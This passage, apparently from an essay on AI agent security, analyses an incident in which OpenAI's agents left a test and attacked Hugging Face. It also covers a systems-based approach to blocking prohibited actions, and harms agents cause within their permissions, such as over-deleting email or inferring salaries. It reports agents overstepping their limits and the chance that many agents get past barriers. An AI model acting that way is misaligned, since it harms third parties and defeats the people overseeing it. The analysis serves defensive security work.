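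Schneier on Security compares the attack on Hugging Face with the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. One difference is that Morris wrote the worm to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI's agents picked Hugging Face themselves. Programmers in 1988 could also learn every method the worm would use by taking its code apart, but nobody could have listed the agents' methods in advance, because the agents found new ones as they went along.

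SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the operator's speed and autonomy were new, but its techniques were not. This is right for a company in Hugging Face's position, where the old advice about isolating code and guarding credentials still applies. The argument is less helpful to a company running the test, which has to work out what its agents might attempt.

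The labels therefore depend heavily on whether one compares an agent with a program or with a person.

| Harm | Compared with a conventional program | Compared with an employee |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting more than the user meant | Amplified, because an ambiguous sentence is now enough | Inherited |
| Working out salaries from permitted files | New, because a program combines only what its programmer chose | Amplified, because an agent can search a whole shared drive quickly |
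| Leaving a test to attack another company | New, because a test program cannot choose its own target | Amplified, because hundreds of agents can work together without rest |

### Blocking an action whatever its cause

People who treat agent security as a systems problem can mostly set aside whether a threat is new. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* aims to prevent prohibited actions "regardless of their cause". Investigators needed weeks to establish why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but an effective barrier would have stopped the agents even if nobody knew why they were attacking.

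One objection is that capable agents will find a way through any barrier. The paper replies that OpenAI's barriers were incomplete, so their failure does not show that better ones would fail. That is reasonable, although a single incident cannot show that better ones would succeed either. Small chances also add up across many agents, as they do across repeated prompt injections. If each of 1,200 agents independently has a one in a thousand chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is about 70 percent. If the agents can share what they learn, the others may then follow.

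Blocking prohibited actions does much less to prevent harm that an agent causes within its permissions, because nobody has prohibited the action. As the paper acknowledges, enforcing a policy does not show that it captures what people intended. Refusing everything the policy does not explicitly allow would block many unforeseen actions, but Anthropic's three agents caused trouble through actions that were already allowed.

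A better policy would help with some of these. The company could limit whom the agent may send text to with any tool, as long as the person writing the rule knows that calendar invitations carry text. It could also withhold offer letters from an agent preparing a budget. But an agent drafting a hiring plan may need both the letters and the budget. In that case, no check on individual files can prevent the subtraction, so the company would have to check what the agent writes instead.

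The email example is different because any useful policy has to let the agent delete email at the user's request. The agent could ask the user to clarify before deleting anything. Anthropic reports that Claude requests clarification on 16.4 percent of turns in the most complex tasks, more than twice the rate in the simplest, though it acknowledges that Claude may not always stop at the right moments. But an agent that misreads a request without noticing the ambiguity has no reason to ask. A mail system that keeps deleted messages for 30 days would let the user recover the other 430, even if nobody had foreseen the misunderstanding.
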